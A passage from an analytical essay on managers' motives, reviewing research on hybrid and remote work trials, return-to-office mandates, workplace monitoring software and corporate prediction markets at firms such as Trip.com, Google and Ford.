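| Quit during the trial, office group | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Quit during the trial, hybrid group | 3.1% | 5.3% |

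The managers' change of mind is the most interesting result here, but it should be interpreted carefully. The survey asked people about their own productivity, so the −2.6% doesn't measure how much managers expected their staff to shirk. A manager could expect to get less done because a team that splits its week between home and office is harder to run. Across the whole trial, people in the office group also raised their estimates about as much as people in the hybrid group. Seeing colleagues work at home may have persuaded them, or opinion in the company may have shifted for some other reason.

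In February 2022 the executive committee extended hybrid working to the whole company. Each departure cost about $20,000 in recruitment and training, so the executives expected that cutting quits by a third would save millions of dollars.

Liang, the company's chairman, co-wrote the papers on both trials. His involvement gave the researchers unusual access, but it also meant that one of them had a stake in the company. Random assignment limits how much that stake could have affected the comparison, and Trip.com had little reason to adopt a policy it knew was losing money.

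### Jobs where output fell

Other studies found that people got less done at home. *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) examined more than 10,000 skilled professionals at an Indian IT company before and during the pandemic. The employees worked longer hours at home, including 18% more outside normal business hours, but produced slightly less, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19%. Meetings and coordination took up more of the day and left less time for uninterrupted work.

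Bloom and colleagues object that this company sent everyone home at once, in a hurry, and that the study had no control group. During the nine months of Ctrip's first trial, business slowed and the home workers took fewer calls than before. Without the control group in the office, whose calls fell further, Ctrip might have concluded that home working had failed.

The objection does not apply to *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (Atkin, Schoar and Shinde, 2023), a randomized trial of data-entry work in India. People assigned to work at home were 18% less productive than those assigned to the office. Two-thirds of the gap was there on the first day, and the rest developed because office workers learned faster. A Bloomberg report summarized by MIT News pointed out that these workers were new to the job, and that people who switch after a long time in the office might do better.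 Ctrip had accepted only people with six months' experience.

The Indian trial also casts doubt on simply letting people choose where to work. Atkin and colleagues found that workers who preferred to be at home were 12% faster and more accurate to begin with, but were 27% less productive at home than in the office. Workers who preferred the office were only 13% less productive at home. This is partly because people with children or other care duties had more reason to want to work from home and more distractions there. At Ctrip, by contrast, people chose after nine months' experience, and everyone who worked at home had a room of their own.

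Even if people produce as much at home, their work may get worse in ways that are hard to count. Marginal Revolution's *Indian work from home data* (2024) quotes research on 48,000 employees of an Indian IT services firm, who submitted as many ideas when they worked at home, but of lower quality. Hybrid working made no measurable difference to the innovation scores in Trip.com's performance reviews, though staff there still spent at least three days a week together.

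A manager in 2019 could therefore reasonably doubt that a whole department could work at home every day. The evidence against working at home two days a week is much weaker.

### Gains in French firms

The trials covered single companies, and firms that agree to a trial may not be typical. *Post-Covid Telework and Productivity* (Askenazy, Di Nallo and Ramajo, 2026) covers 6,593 French firms with about three million employees. Almost all telework in France is hybrid, typically two days a week, and fewer than 3% of private-sector employees are fully remote. The study compared the share of each firm's staff who teleworked in April 2022 with the firm's productivity growth since 2019, measured as value added per full-time worker.

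Productivity growth was 0.7 to 1.0 points higher where the share of teleworkers was 10 percentage points higher. This correlation alone does not prove that telework helped. A well-run firm might adopt telework sooner and also grow faster for other reasons, while a firm in trouble might adopt it to save money.

To get around the problem, Askenazy and colleagues used the buildings that firms occupied in December 2019, before anyone knew about the pandemic. A firm that rents a separate office can give up the lease when its staff work at home, but a firm whose offices are inside a factory cannot stop renting part of the factory. Staff in separate offices were also used to working apart from the people in the shops and plants. The share of teleworkers was eventually 8 to 17 percentage points higher at firms that rented such offices than at similar firms that did not. If the offices affected productivity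 only by encouraging telework, the productivity growth associated with them can be used to estimate the effect of telework itself. By this method, a 10-point increase in the share of teleworkers raised productivity by about 2.7%.

The condition about the offices is the weak point, because firms that rented separate offices might have come through the pandemic better anyway. But among firms with almost no teleworkers, those that rented such offices were no more productive than the rest, which suggests that the offices did not help by themselves. The estimate fell to about 1.5% when the researchers controlled for each firm's growth rate before the pandemic, which they could do only for a smaller sample.

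Value added is a firm's revenue minus what it pays for supplies and rent, so a firm that gives up an office looks more productive even if nobody works any better. But the reductions in office space seem too small to explain the whole gain.

The larger estimate also applies only to firms that took up telework because of their premises, about 28% of the sample. Among firms without separate rented offices, the link between telework and productivity was weaker and could have been due to chance. The gains levelled off when more than about 22% of a firm's staff teleworked, perhaps because it became harder to coordinate people. The French study cites research by Battiston and colleagues, who attributed a loss of 2 to 4% among call handlers for the British police to coordination problems.

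Together with the Trip.com trial, these results make it likely that many firms missed out on a modest profit by refusing hybrid working. They don't support the same conclusion about full-time home working.

### Doubt or a wish to watch

A manager who refuses home working may honestly not know whether it will pay, or may like to have staff in view. A simple rule, again with mostly invented numbers, shows how to tell these apart. A firm adopts home working if, for each worker:

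*p × gain − (1 − p) × loss > value placed on seeing staff*

Here *p* is the firm's estimate of the chance that home working will succeed. Suppose success would earn the firm $2,000 a year per worker, roughly what Ctrip gained, and failure would cost it $3,000. A firm that places no value on seeing its staff will adopt home working once it thinks the chance of success is above 60%. A firm that values seeing them at $1,500 per worker will wait until the chance is above 90%, and one that values it at $2,500 will refuse even if it is certain of success.

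If nobody has good evidence and all three firms put the chance at 50%, they all refuse. Strong evidence should persuade the first firm quickly and the second more slowly, but it will not persuade the third. A manager's desire for control can therefore look like ordinary caution for a long time, because the manager keeps asking for more proof.

Managers who are honestly unsure should also judge each arrangement by the evidence for it, accepting two days a week at home for experienced engineers but still refusing to let new data-entry workers stay home all week. They also have reason to welcome a cheap trial. Managers who want to keep staff in view have less reason to want one, and would be expected to object to home working even in jobs where it has done well, unless they can watch staff some other way.

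Some of the evidence is consistent with managers honestly doubting that remote work would function. James Gorman, then the chief executive of Morgan Stanley, said in 2020 that three months earlier he would have refused to test whether the bank could run with 90% of its employees at home, because "the downside of being wrong on that is massive". The remark appears in slides from a Boston Fed panel on remote work. The pandemic forced the bank to try it anyway, and Gorman acknowledged that the bank was functioning well.

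Owners of small businesses changed their minds too. In surveys reported in *The Rise of Remote Work* (Bartik, Cullen and colleagues, 2024), 70% of owners said in early 2020 that remote work had lowered productivity, but by 2021 the median owner reported a gain. Owners lose their own money by sticking to an unprofitable preference, so they have more reason than salaried managers to give it up. But they may have been right in early 2020, because remote work could have gone badly at first and improved as people bought equipment and got used to it.

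Ctrip's executives gave two other reasons for not having tried home working sooner, neither of which was about control. They expected rivals to copy the scheme if it succeeded, and competition would then remove the profit and leave Ctrip with the cost of the experiment. Most of the senior managers also had few shares and small bonuses, so a success would earn them almost nothing, while a failure could damage their careers. Liang, who owned a large stake in the company, had no such worries and had to persuade them. In terms of the rule, a manager's own gains and losses can differ from the firm's, so a manager with no interest in watching people may still turn down something profitable.

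Doubt alone is a weaker explanation for what happened after the first trial. Bloom and colleagues expected other firms to copy Ctrip after seeing its success. Yet ten years later, according to the 2022 paper, no major Chinese firm offered hybrid working, and managers at Trip.com itself still feared that people would underperform at home. They could reasonably reply that engineers work in teams and that their work is harder to measure than that of call-centre staff. Still, one might have expected a company whose fears about shirking had already proved wrong to worry less the second time.

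Promotions at the call centre offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. Home workers were about half as likely to be promoted as office workers who performed equally well. Some employees and managers thought that supervisors overlooked people they did not see, which would mean that promotion depended partly on being seen. Home workers may also have missed the chance to learn how to lead a team, or may not have wanted a promotion that would bring them back to the office. The hybrid trial found no clear difference in promotions.

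Trip.com's executive committee made the 2022 decision, and its members mostly saw it as a way to save on recruitment. The managers who supervised the teams had become more optimistic about their own productivity, but the survey had no question about whether they would still have preferred everyone in the office. The decision therefore does not show that Trip.com's managers no longer wanted to have their staff in view.

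## Return-to-office mandates and the monitoring of remote staff

A return-to-office mandate is an employer's order that staff who have worked from home spend set days in the office. Before 2020, few managers had seen a whole department work from home, so those who refused to allow it may simply have doubted that it could work. By mid-2021, managers had watched it happen for more than a year, and many ordered people back anyway.

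Chief executives mostly defended return-to-office mandates as good for the work. Andy Jassy of Amazon thought people invent things and learn from one another more easily in person, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase argued that mentoring and innovation depend on working in person (Zillman, 2026, *Fortune 500 bosses demanding staff return to the office share one trait*). But Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, said that many workers say a mandate "is about control, not performance" (Thier, 2024, *Bosses are using RTO mandates as a way to ‘blame employees’*).

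### Which firms called people back

Ding and Ma (2023), in *Return-to-Office Mandates*, tried to infer the motive for mandates from the kinds of firm that issued them. They searched by hand for announcements by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed firms, and found 137 that had announced a mandate between 2020 and mid-2023, many of them between April 2021 and March 2022. About 60% of the 137 were in manufacturing or in finance, insurance and real estate.

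Mandates were more common at firms whose shares had done badly and at firms with "male and powerful CEOs", a phrase Tech.co's *Return-To-Office Mandates Aren’t Making Companies More Profitable* quotes from the revised paper. Power here meant the chief executive's pay divided by the average pay of the firm's four highest-paid executives. In IT Brew's *RTO mandates don’t help businesses succeed, but decimate staff morale, study finds* (2024), Ma added that firms owned by institutional investors were less likely to issue mandates, and that chief executives with a large stake in their firm were no more likely to issue one than the rest.

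Ding and Ma then compared the change at each firm after its mandate with the change at other firms over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups. For example, if ratings fell by 0.3 points at firms with mandates and by 0.1 at the others, the estimated effect of the mandates would be a fall of 0.2 points. On Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, scores for job satisfaction, work-life balance and senior management fell. Profits and stock market value did not change significantly.

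### Inferring a motive

Ding and Ma had no direct evidence of why firms issued mandates, so they reasoned by elimination. Chief executives with the most shares did not issue more mandates, although they had the most to gain if they expected mandates to make their firms more valuable. Firms owned by professional investors issued fewer, although those investors should also have welcomed mandates that raised a firm's value. Executives whose share price had fallen needed an explanation for their investors, and Ma thinks "lazy employees" was a convenient one. Ding and Ma call the results "consistent with" managers who want to reassert control and to blame employees for poor performance.

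The result on share ownership also fits poorly with this conclusion. If executives were sacrificing profit for control, those with large shareholdings should have issued fewer mandates, since they would bear more of the loss, but Ma reports no link between share ownership and mandates. We would expect this if executives thought a mandate would make little difference to profits, and the profit figures suggest they were right.

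A powerful chief executive can also impose an unpopular policy for any reason, so the pay measure may only show who was able to issue a mandate. A falling share price gives honest managers a reason to try something new. And an executive who wants an excuse for a bad year may have no interest in controlling or monitoring staff.

Unchanged profits are weak evidence that office work made no difference. A gain of 1 or 2% among office staff would be hard to detect in the profits of a firm that also has factories or shops. Many employees may also have ignored the orders to return. According to Thier, office occupancy in large American cities had stayed just below 50% since vaccines became widely available.

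Ding and Ma's data also did not record how many days each firm required. This matters because a firm that replaced full-time home working with three days in the office was adopting roughly the arrangement that had worked at Trip.com, and only five-day mandates ruled that arrangement out. Flynn, Ghent and Nair (2024), in *Determinants and Consequences of Return to Office Policies*, searched news reports and company filings for 2,808 American listed firms and found that 800 had announced a clear policy by June 2023. In their first announcements, 64% of these firms chose a hybrid policy, with at least one day in the office and one at home. Only 9% wanted most staff in the office all week, and 11% let most staff stay at home all week.

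Five-day mandates have since become more common. By June 2026, a third of American companies required everyone in the office full time, according to an essay Knowledge at Wharton republished from The New York Times. The studies of mandates from 2020 to 2023 therefore mostly describe a milder policy than the one many employees now complain about.

Flynn and colleagues also examined which firms had strict office policies. Firms in cities with expensive offices allowed more home working, as expected if they were weighing costs. But the size of the firm and the age and sex of its chief executive were more consistent predictors. Larger firms and those with older or male chief executives were more likely to require office attendance, even after the researchers controlled for industry and city. Flynn and colleagues conclude that these policies may reflect managers' preferences more than economic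 trade-offs.

Executives may prefer the office for reasons other than control, though. A 65-year-old executive may sincerely believe in a way of running a company that has worked for forty years. Share prices showed no significant reaction to the announcements, so investors do not seem to have judged the policy any better than executives did. Flynn and colleagues suggest that firms may have chosen well, or that neither they nor the market knew which policy was best.

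### Leaders who want power

Marissa Shandell, Courtney Elliott and Adam Grant of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School surveyed 359 American leaders in one of their three studies, described in HR Reporter's *Narcissistic leaders more likely to resist remote work*. Leaders who were more narcissistic, meaning more self-centred and entitled, were more opposed to remote work. Desire for power and desire for status each explained part of this link.

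In the Knowledge at Wharton essay, the researchers add that leaders' views on home working did not depend on how much they trusted their employees. This is better evidence about motives than the stock market data. If leaders opposed home working mainly because they feared shirking, the least trusting leaders should have opposed it most.

The researchers could not give personality tests to Fortune 500 chief executives, so they scored 259 of them on the size of their photographs and signatures in company reports and on their pay relative to other senior leaders. Those who scored higher made more negative public statements about remote work. But Ding and Ma used a measure close to relative pay to gauge power, so the two studies partly use the same evidence to measure different things.

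In the third study, an experiment with 546 leaders, some participants first reflected on how a bold, assertive ego had helped Steve Jobs at Apple and Larry Ellison at Oracle. They then scored an average of 3.69 for resistance to remote work, compared with 3.40 for the control group, and a stronger desire for power accounted for part of the difference. This shows that a leader's self-image can influence their opinion of remote work. Its influence on company policy is less clear, because nobody in the experiment had to face the consequences of a mandate. The exercise may also have suggested that great companies need a forceful boss in the room, which someone could believe without being vain. The researchers warn that leaders who reject remote work are not necessarily egomaniacs.

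### Work that improved in the office

Equity analysts work for brokerage firms and forecast the profits of listed companies. Their forecasts measure output much more clearly than company accounts do, because anyone can later compare a forecast with the profit the company reports. In *Return-to-Office Mandates Enhance Analyst Performance but Increase Turnover*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Peixin Li, Baolian Wang and Jiawei Yu studied 35 mandates at 23 brokerage firms between 2020 and 2023. Most of the mandates required two or three days a week in the office. They compared analysts under a mandate with analysts elsewhere who were forecasting the same companies' profits at about the same time.

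Forecast errors fell by 14.9% after a mandate. For a company with a $30 share price, the typical error in forecast profit per share fell from 21.4 cents to 18.2 cents. The improvement appeared in 2020–2021 and in the following two years, so lockdowns alone do not explain it.

Analysts aged 35 or under and those with less than three years' experience improved substantially, while older and more experienced analysts hardly changed. Analysts with colleagues who covered related industries also gained more. These patterns suggest that people were learning from those around them. If the office had helped mainly by letting managers watch for idleness, experienced analysts should have improved too, unless they had been working just as hard at home.

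One result does suggest that analysts had put in less effort at home. Nearly all the improvement was in forecasts for smaller, less traded companies, which matter less to an analyst's career. At home, analysts had apparently kept up the work that their clients would notice and neglected the rest. A manager who suspected this would have been right, and could have called people back for that reason rather than out of a desire for power.

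Contacts outside the firm may also matter. *Forecasting Earnings from Home* (2026) compared analysts by how much they had benefited from meeting well-informed people in person. Those who had benefited most lost more accuracy during the lockdown, and their advantage returned when restrictions ended. The effect was stronger for star analysts, who presumably needed a mentor less.

*The Value of One Office Day a Month* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that offers a way to separate learning from supervision. The trial took place at Tempo BPO, a Turkish company that answers customers' calls for other businesses. The company split 248 volunteers who worked entirely from home into two groups by staff number. Those with odd numbers came to the office together on one fixed day a month for nine months, and the others stayed at home. Pay, shifts and tasks stayed the same,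 and the same software recorded everyone's calls.

By the end of the trial, the employees who visited the office were handling 7.8% more calls an hour, and 13.7% of them had left, compared with 21.0% of the others. Customer ratings and checks of recorded calls showed no drop in quality. The company estimated that it gained five times what it spent on transport and meals.

The gain in speed built up over several office visits and lasted for at least five months after the visits stopped. Employees who worked harder only because a team leader was watching would have had little reason to keep it up at home. Employees also reported more regular feedback from managers, and those who had sat next to each other were more likely to stay in touch. They were young, about 23 on average, and did a standardized job, so the result may not apply to engineers or lawyers. Still, it suggests that a firm can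 get some of the benefits of the office from one day a month, and would need further reasons to require five days a week.

### Who left after a mandate

Mandates may also lead firms to lose the employees they most want to keep. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain*, used more than three million online career profiles to follow staff at 54 large technology and financial firms. After a mandate, turnover was 13 to 14% higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The increase was nearly three times as large for women as for men, and larger for skilled employees than for less skilled ones.

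Middle and senior managers also left in greater numbers than junior staff, which complicates the idea that managers as a group want everyone back where they can see them. A chief executive's mandate takes away department heads' freedom to work at home, and before the pandemic managers had more of that freedom than anyone else. The person who gains control from a mandate may be several levels above the managers who have to enforce it.

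Hiring slowed too. Vacancies stayed open for 63 days on average instead of 51, and the rate of hiring fell by 17%. Ding and colleagues see this as a sign that the firms had become less attractive to applicants. But they also note that some executives use mandates as a quiet substitute for layoffs. This could explain some of the slowdown, because a firm that wanted fewer staff would welcome departures and be slow to replace people. Its motive would then be to cut costs, although a mandate would still be a poor way to save money if the best people left first.

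At the brokerage firms, annual turnover among analysts rose from 15.2% to 17.6% after a mandate, but only in 2020 and 2021. By 2022 most of the industry had similar rules, so analysts who disliked them had fewer places to go. A firm that valued control would therefore lose fewer analysts by issuing a mandate after its rivals had done so.

### Software that watches people at home

Managers who want to observe staff at work can also do so remotely, using monitoring software. This software typically records digital activity, which is an input to the work, not its result. *Worker Monitoring, Motivation, and Productivity* describes a trade-off for employers, in which monitoring may make shirking easier to spot but may also make workers less motivated.

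Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, tested such software in a randomized trial. They hired 434 people through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and began by monitoring all of them. They then divided the workers into low and high performers according to their productivity so far. Within each half, chance decided whether a worker stayed under surveillance and whether the manager gave performance as the reason. Clark, in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, describes the six resulting groups:

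| Performance so far | Software | What the manager told the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stays on | You need to improve, so you must keep it on |
| Low | Can go off | You need to improve; you may turn it off |
| Low | Stays on | You need to improve; keep it on (no reason given) |
| High | Can go off | You did well, so you no longer need it |
| High | Stays on | You did well; keep it on |
| High | Can go off | You did well; you may turn it off (no reason given) |

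Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average. Its effect depended on whether the manager's decision made sense to the worker. Low performers who had to keep the monitoring software on and were given no reason produced about 17% less than low performers who could turn it off. High performers who could turn it off and were given no reason produced 17% less than those who remained under surveillance.

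The second result is surprising because good workers might be expected to welcome the end of surveillance. They did not report greater job satisfaction, and said they would rather have more pay. Lyons concludes that workers want to understand why managers make decisions. Short freelance jobs are a limited test of this, since permanent employees have more chances to find out what a manager is thinking. Everyone also started under surveillance, so the trial measures the effect of removing it and cannot show how people would have worked if they had never been monitored.

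The trial's results are consistent with wider research. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Employees had a more positive view of monitoring when it was open and less invasive. Employers therefore have good reason to explain what the software is for if they want better work, and less reason if they mainly want to assert their authority, although many firms probably omit the explanation through carelessness.

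Monitoring can improve work in some settings. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, ran a field experiment in Kenya with remote workers who earned money directly from only some of their tasks. They made the monitoring more obvious to the workers without changing pay or the monitoring technology, and the workers did better on the tasks that did not directly earn them money. This resembles the result for analysts, whose least rewarded forecasts improved the most when they returned to the office. Monitoring may be least necessary where people's pay or careers already depend on the quality of their work.

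### Attendance records and the quality of work

Even if people work better when they feel watched, their manager may not be able to tell who is doing bad work. Stephan Meier of Columbia Business School told Confino (2024), in *How unpopular are return-to-office mandates?*, that managers without good measures of performance use the shortcut of asking "do I see their face". He added that people could waste time just as well in the office, where they used to play Microsoft Solitaire.

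Several large employers have started measuring attendance itself. Meta told staff that managers would check their badge swipes and that repeated absences could lead to lower ratings or dismissal. The accounting firm EY used turnstile data after some British teams ignored a rule to come in twice a week. Google employees adopted the slogan "Check my work, not my badge" in response to a similar crackdown.

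Badge records show whether an analyst was in the office, but not whether the analyst's forecasts were accurate. The researchers compared forecasts with the profits that companies later reported and found that mandates made analysts more accurate. A broker that kept only attendance records could not have detected this improvement or identified the analysts who had been neglecting smaller companies.

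Tempo BPO checked the work directly. Each month its quality department took ten random calls from each employee and judged whether the customer had received correct information and a suitable solution. Suppose an employee gives wrong information in one call out of ten, and the checkers recognize every mistake they hear. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one mistake is:

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%*

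After three months it is 96%, so the checkers will probably find this employee even though they listen to only a small fraction of the calls. In the terms Manheim and Homewood use for human review of AI systems, the checkers have low coverage but high detection. A turnstile covers almost all the staff but detects no mistakes.

Activity software falls somewhere between the two. It may show that someone has done nothing all afternoon, which a firm would reasonably want to know. But it also makes an employee who types steadily and gets the answer wrong look busier than one who stops to check a doubtful figure. General Electric had the same problem at Lynn, where judging operators by tape time made the careful ones look idle.

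A log of the AI payments a manager has approved also records only activity. To learn whether the manager was catching errors, the firm would have to check a random sample of the released payments against the original invoices.

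## Prediction markets inside companies

An internal prediction market lets everyone compare a manager's judgment with a forecast the manager does not control. It does not make staff harder to supervise, as working from home does. Dozens of companies have tried these markets, and the forecasts were often accurate, but most of the companies soon stopped using them.

### How staff bet on a deadline

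In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a new product ships by 30 June and nothing if it ships late. If *p* is the chance that it ships on time, the contract is worth on average:

*p × $1 + (1 − p) × $0 = p dollars*

A price of 80 cents therefore implies an 80% chance. Suppose a tester knows about a serious fault and thinks the chance is only 30%. The tester can sell contracts at 80 cents, expecting to gain 50 cents on each. These sales lower the price, and if others who know about the fault also sell, it might settle at 35 cents. The tester never has to tell the project's manager that the schedule is unrealistic.

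Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, reviewed the record of corporate prediction markets in 2021 for Upstart, a lending company. Their review, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, cites a trial at Siemens in which traders were sure that a software project would miss its deadline, while the company's planning tools still suggested that it could finish on time.

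### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

The best data come from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which compared markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465, from the whole company | 902, from marketing, engineering and design | 57, chosen for their expertise |
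| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly vehicle sales; appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
| Mean squared error, compared with company experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8 to 9% lower |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared misses, so percentage improvements look larger in it than in ordinary units. If Ford's expert typically missed a model's weekly sales by 1,000 vehicles, a 26% reduction in mean squared error would mean the market typically missed by about 860.

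Ford offers the fairest comparison, because it employs specialists to forecast sales and plans production around their figures. At Google and Koch, the experts only helped write the questions, by dividing the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and they may have taken less care. But Ford's data covered only six models over 13 weeks, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The most accurate forecast would also have given some weight to both the market price and Ford's expert.

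Prices at Google and Koch were also roughly calibrated, meaning events priced at 70 cents happened about 70% of the time. Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that this is a weak standard. Someone who gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about which team would win. The comparison with experts, though flawed, is better evidence that the markets were useful.

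Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. After allowing for other biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that contracts on a project finishing on time cost about 24 cents per dollar more than they turned out to be worth. People who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. They may have wanted to impress management, or they may have believed in their own team. Optimism also rose with Google's share price, and a 2% increase was associated with prices 3 to 4 points higher for good outcomes. More experienced traders bet against the optimists, and by the end of the period the bias had essentially disappeared. Ford's traders also overrated new car features, especially those with mixed support among staff, but that market ran too briefly to show whether they would have learned.

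Cowgill, one of the researchers, had a stake in the success of Google's markets because he had helped set them up and worked at the company until 2009. Still, at least one Google executive took the prices seriously. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior person for a new team, and traders had bet heavily against a hire. At a company meeting, the executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" and announced changes to the search. Google made the hire that quarter.

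### What happened to the markets

Yagudin and colleagues list 27 well-known organizations that have tried prediction markets, including General Electric, Microsoft and Goldman Sachs, and report that most used them only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with Caltech academics ended. Google's first market wound down after the people who started it left.

Google started another prediction market in 2020, and within about a year more than 10,000 employees had made 175,000 predictions. Employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* saw no sign that executives paid much attention to it. Staff mostly used it to guess when they would have to return to the office. Dan Schwarz, who created the market, still described it as Google's current one in Asterisk (2026).

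Some markets closed for reasons other than neglect. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for a market to be closed or limited in scope after its prices had indicated trouble with a project. One project became a debacle that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name but think most readers would have heard of. There is no count of markets that stayed open after equally bad forecasts, so these four cases show that managers sometimes suppress a market but not how often.

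### Hanson's explanation: authority and excuses

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised the trading rule that Ford and Koch used. He thinks many managers do not want accurate forecasts, because forecasts would make them accountable. In *Heads In The Sand*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that when a project fails, its managers like to say "No one could have foreseen that." They would find this harder to say if the company's home page had shown a 20% chance of success for months. Google did put its prediction-market prices on its internal home page.

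*Prediction Market Quotes*, which Hanson published on Overcoming Bias, includes reasons of this kind from people who turned prediction markets down. The chief executive of a leading bank called one risk-tracking system "remarkable" but would not use it, saying that "the only person who tells my board about unexploded bombs in this bank" was the chief executive or a direct report. An official who advised the head of a G7 government called an experiment a success but ended it because it "interferes with our ability to shape the narrative" about policy.

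Hanson heard these remarks second-hand, from an unnamed person who had spent several years promoting prediction markets. A promoter may best remember the refusals that make customers look bad. But a bank chief who only wanted a polite way to decline could have said the system cost too much.

The bank chief would have lost no decision right. A decision right is the recognized power to make a particular choice, whoever supplies the information for it. A market only gives advice, and managers can leave it running and ignore it, as some ignore the results of hiring tests. If they still object, they must be protecting something else, such as their reputation for knowing best or their power to choose what the board hears. An AI system that made decisions on its own would also take away the decision right, and its record could be compared with that of the manager it replaced. If Hanson is right,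 managers can be expected to resist such a system even where it makes their staff easier to supervise.

A market can also help one manager and harm another. Rhode, in *The Emergence of Prediction Markets Within Business Firms*, describes how senior people at Microsoft created one for a team of programmers on whether their project manager would meet a deadline. Rhode could see why they wanted the information, but thought that asking for it this way was hard to reconcile with having a boss in charge of the team. The market told the senior people things about the work that they could not learn from the project manager's reports. In the four cases at other companies, senior managers instead wanted less information, perhaps because they had backed the projects themselves.

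Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest other possible motives for those four closures. Senior managers may already have known about the trouble and wanted to keep the staff hopeful. They may also have worried about insider trading, because employees who can see that an important project is about to fail have inside information. Hal Varian, the company's chief economist, described this as the main problem with Google's first market. Executives could not safely ask the staff the questions they most wanted answered, such as whether an acquisition would go through. Managers who avoid those questions are trying to comply with the law, and may not object to being proved wrong.

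Hanson has sometimes been less certain. In *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), notes from an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, he called it "unclear" why organizations were reluctant to use prediction markets and suggested resistance from people in power as one possible reason.

### The rival explanation: too much trouble for too little

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies drop prediction markets than about why they do. They accept that the markets can be politically disruptive, but give at least as much weight to practical problems.

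Good questions are hard to write. Each has to concern something employees know about and managers are unsure of, and it needs an answer nobody can dispute afterwards. Even "Will the product ship by June?" can be disputed if the company releases the product to ten test customers in May. Google has a team of moderators who correct the questions employees submit.

A market also needs many traders, and most companies don't have enough. According to a reader's comment on the review, Schwarz has recommended having more than 10,000 employees. The traders' time is expensive too. If 20 people who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs $1,000 to $40,000 in wages.

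A market's forecast may not be very useful, because it helps only if it changes a decision. Suppose a company would cancel a project only if its chance of success fell below 20%. If trading lowers the estimate from 80% to 40%, the company has learned a lot but still continues the project. Hanson told GiveWell that managers often do not know how to act on a plain forecast. Hanson would prefer markets that estimate, for example, what sales would be under each of two plans. Those would be more useful, but traders would also be judging a manager's choice before the manager had made it.

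Schwarz, who has spent years trying to find customers for forecasts, reaches a similar view in Asterisk. Metaculus, a public forecasting website where Schwarz used to work, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but they have had very little effect on institutions. Few of these forecasts could have embarrassed a particular manager, so fear of exposure probably isn't the only reason people ignored them.

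In Marginal Revolution's *What is failure?* (2007), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people form firms to build consensus and morale, and doubts that forecasting is their purpose. A prediction market gives some employees a financial reason to hope that their colleagues' project fails, and a manager could object to that without fearing the forecast.

### Why companies buy forecasting software

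Sempere's main argument against Hanson is that companies pay for other kinds of forecast. They buy software that predicts sales, supplies and the weather, and investors value some of the firms that sell it very highly. If managers feared accurate predictions, they would have refused this software too. Sempere concludes that prediction markets failed because they took too much work, performed too poorly or applied to too few decisions.

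Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland also posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader replied that such software does not threaten executives in the same way. The reader argued that its forecasts are probably not visible to every employee, and that nobody expects an executive to predict the weather. The software also cannot show staff what will happen to sales if the company adopts the chief executive's plan, the reader added. Sempere answered that some of these products predict how long projects will take and which employees will leave, both of which managers have to forecast.

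This answer deals with the point about the weather but not the one about visibility. A manager who buys scheduling software can usually decide who sees the results, and can correct the plan before anyone else knows it was wrong. In a prediction market, hundreds of colleagues see the price when the manager does. The software's popularity therefore shows that managers will pay for forecasts, including some about their own work, but it doesn't show that they will accept forecasts they can't keep private.

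The three reviewers disagree about how much to infer from the closures. Sempere thinks that if the markets were as good as their supporters say, companies like Google and Microsoft would have kept using them. Yagudin replies that many good management techniques remain little known or unused. Lifland cannot tell whether the markets were not worth running or managers let them lapse because they felt undermined.

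### Tests of the two explanations

If managers mainly fear for their authority, they should tolerate markets on outside events and close those on their own projects. Koch's record fits this, since its traders bet on commodity prices and elections, which didn't reflect on any manager's work, and its markets were still running after almost five years. But the practical explanation also fits, because questions about published prices are easy to write and settle. The markets may also have lasted because a senior manager in strategic planning had started them and had an interest in keeping them. A better test would compare markets on internal projects within one company to see whether they closed after bad news or after people stopped trading.

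Another test would be to change who sees the forecast. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested letting only the bank's chief executive consult the market. Ordinary traders have to see the price, but a company could instead ask employees privately for their estimates and send the average only to the chief executive. This would cost about as much as any other staff survey. If executives who had refused a market accepted the private version, their objection would have been to other people seeing the forecast.

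AI may provide the clearest test of what held these markets back, because an AI forecaster needs no crowd of traders. Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and he expects that people will prefer to ask a chatbot rather than look up a market price. If the main obstacles were cost and too few traders, companies will probably start using AI to forecast their own deadlines and let boards and staff see the results. If Hanson is right, managers will buy the forecasts but keep control of who can read them.

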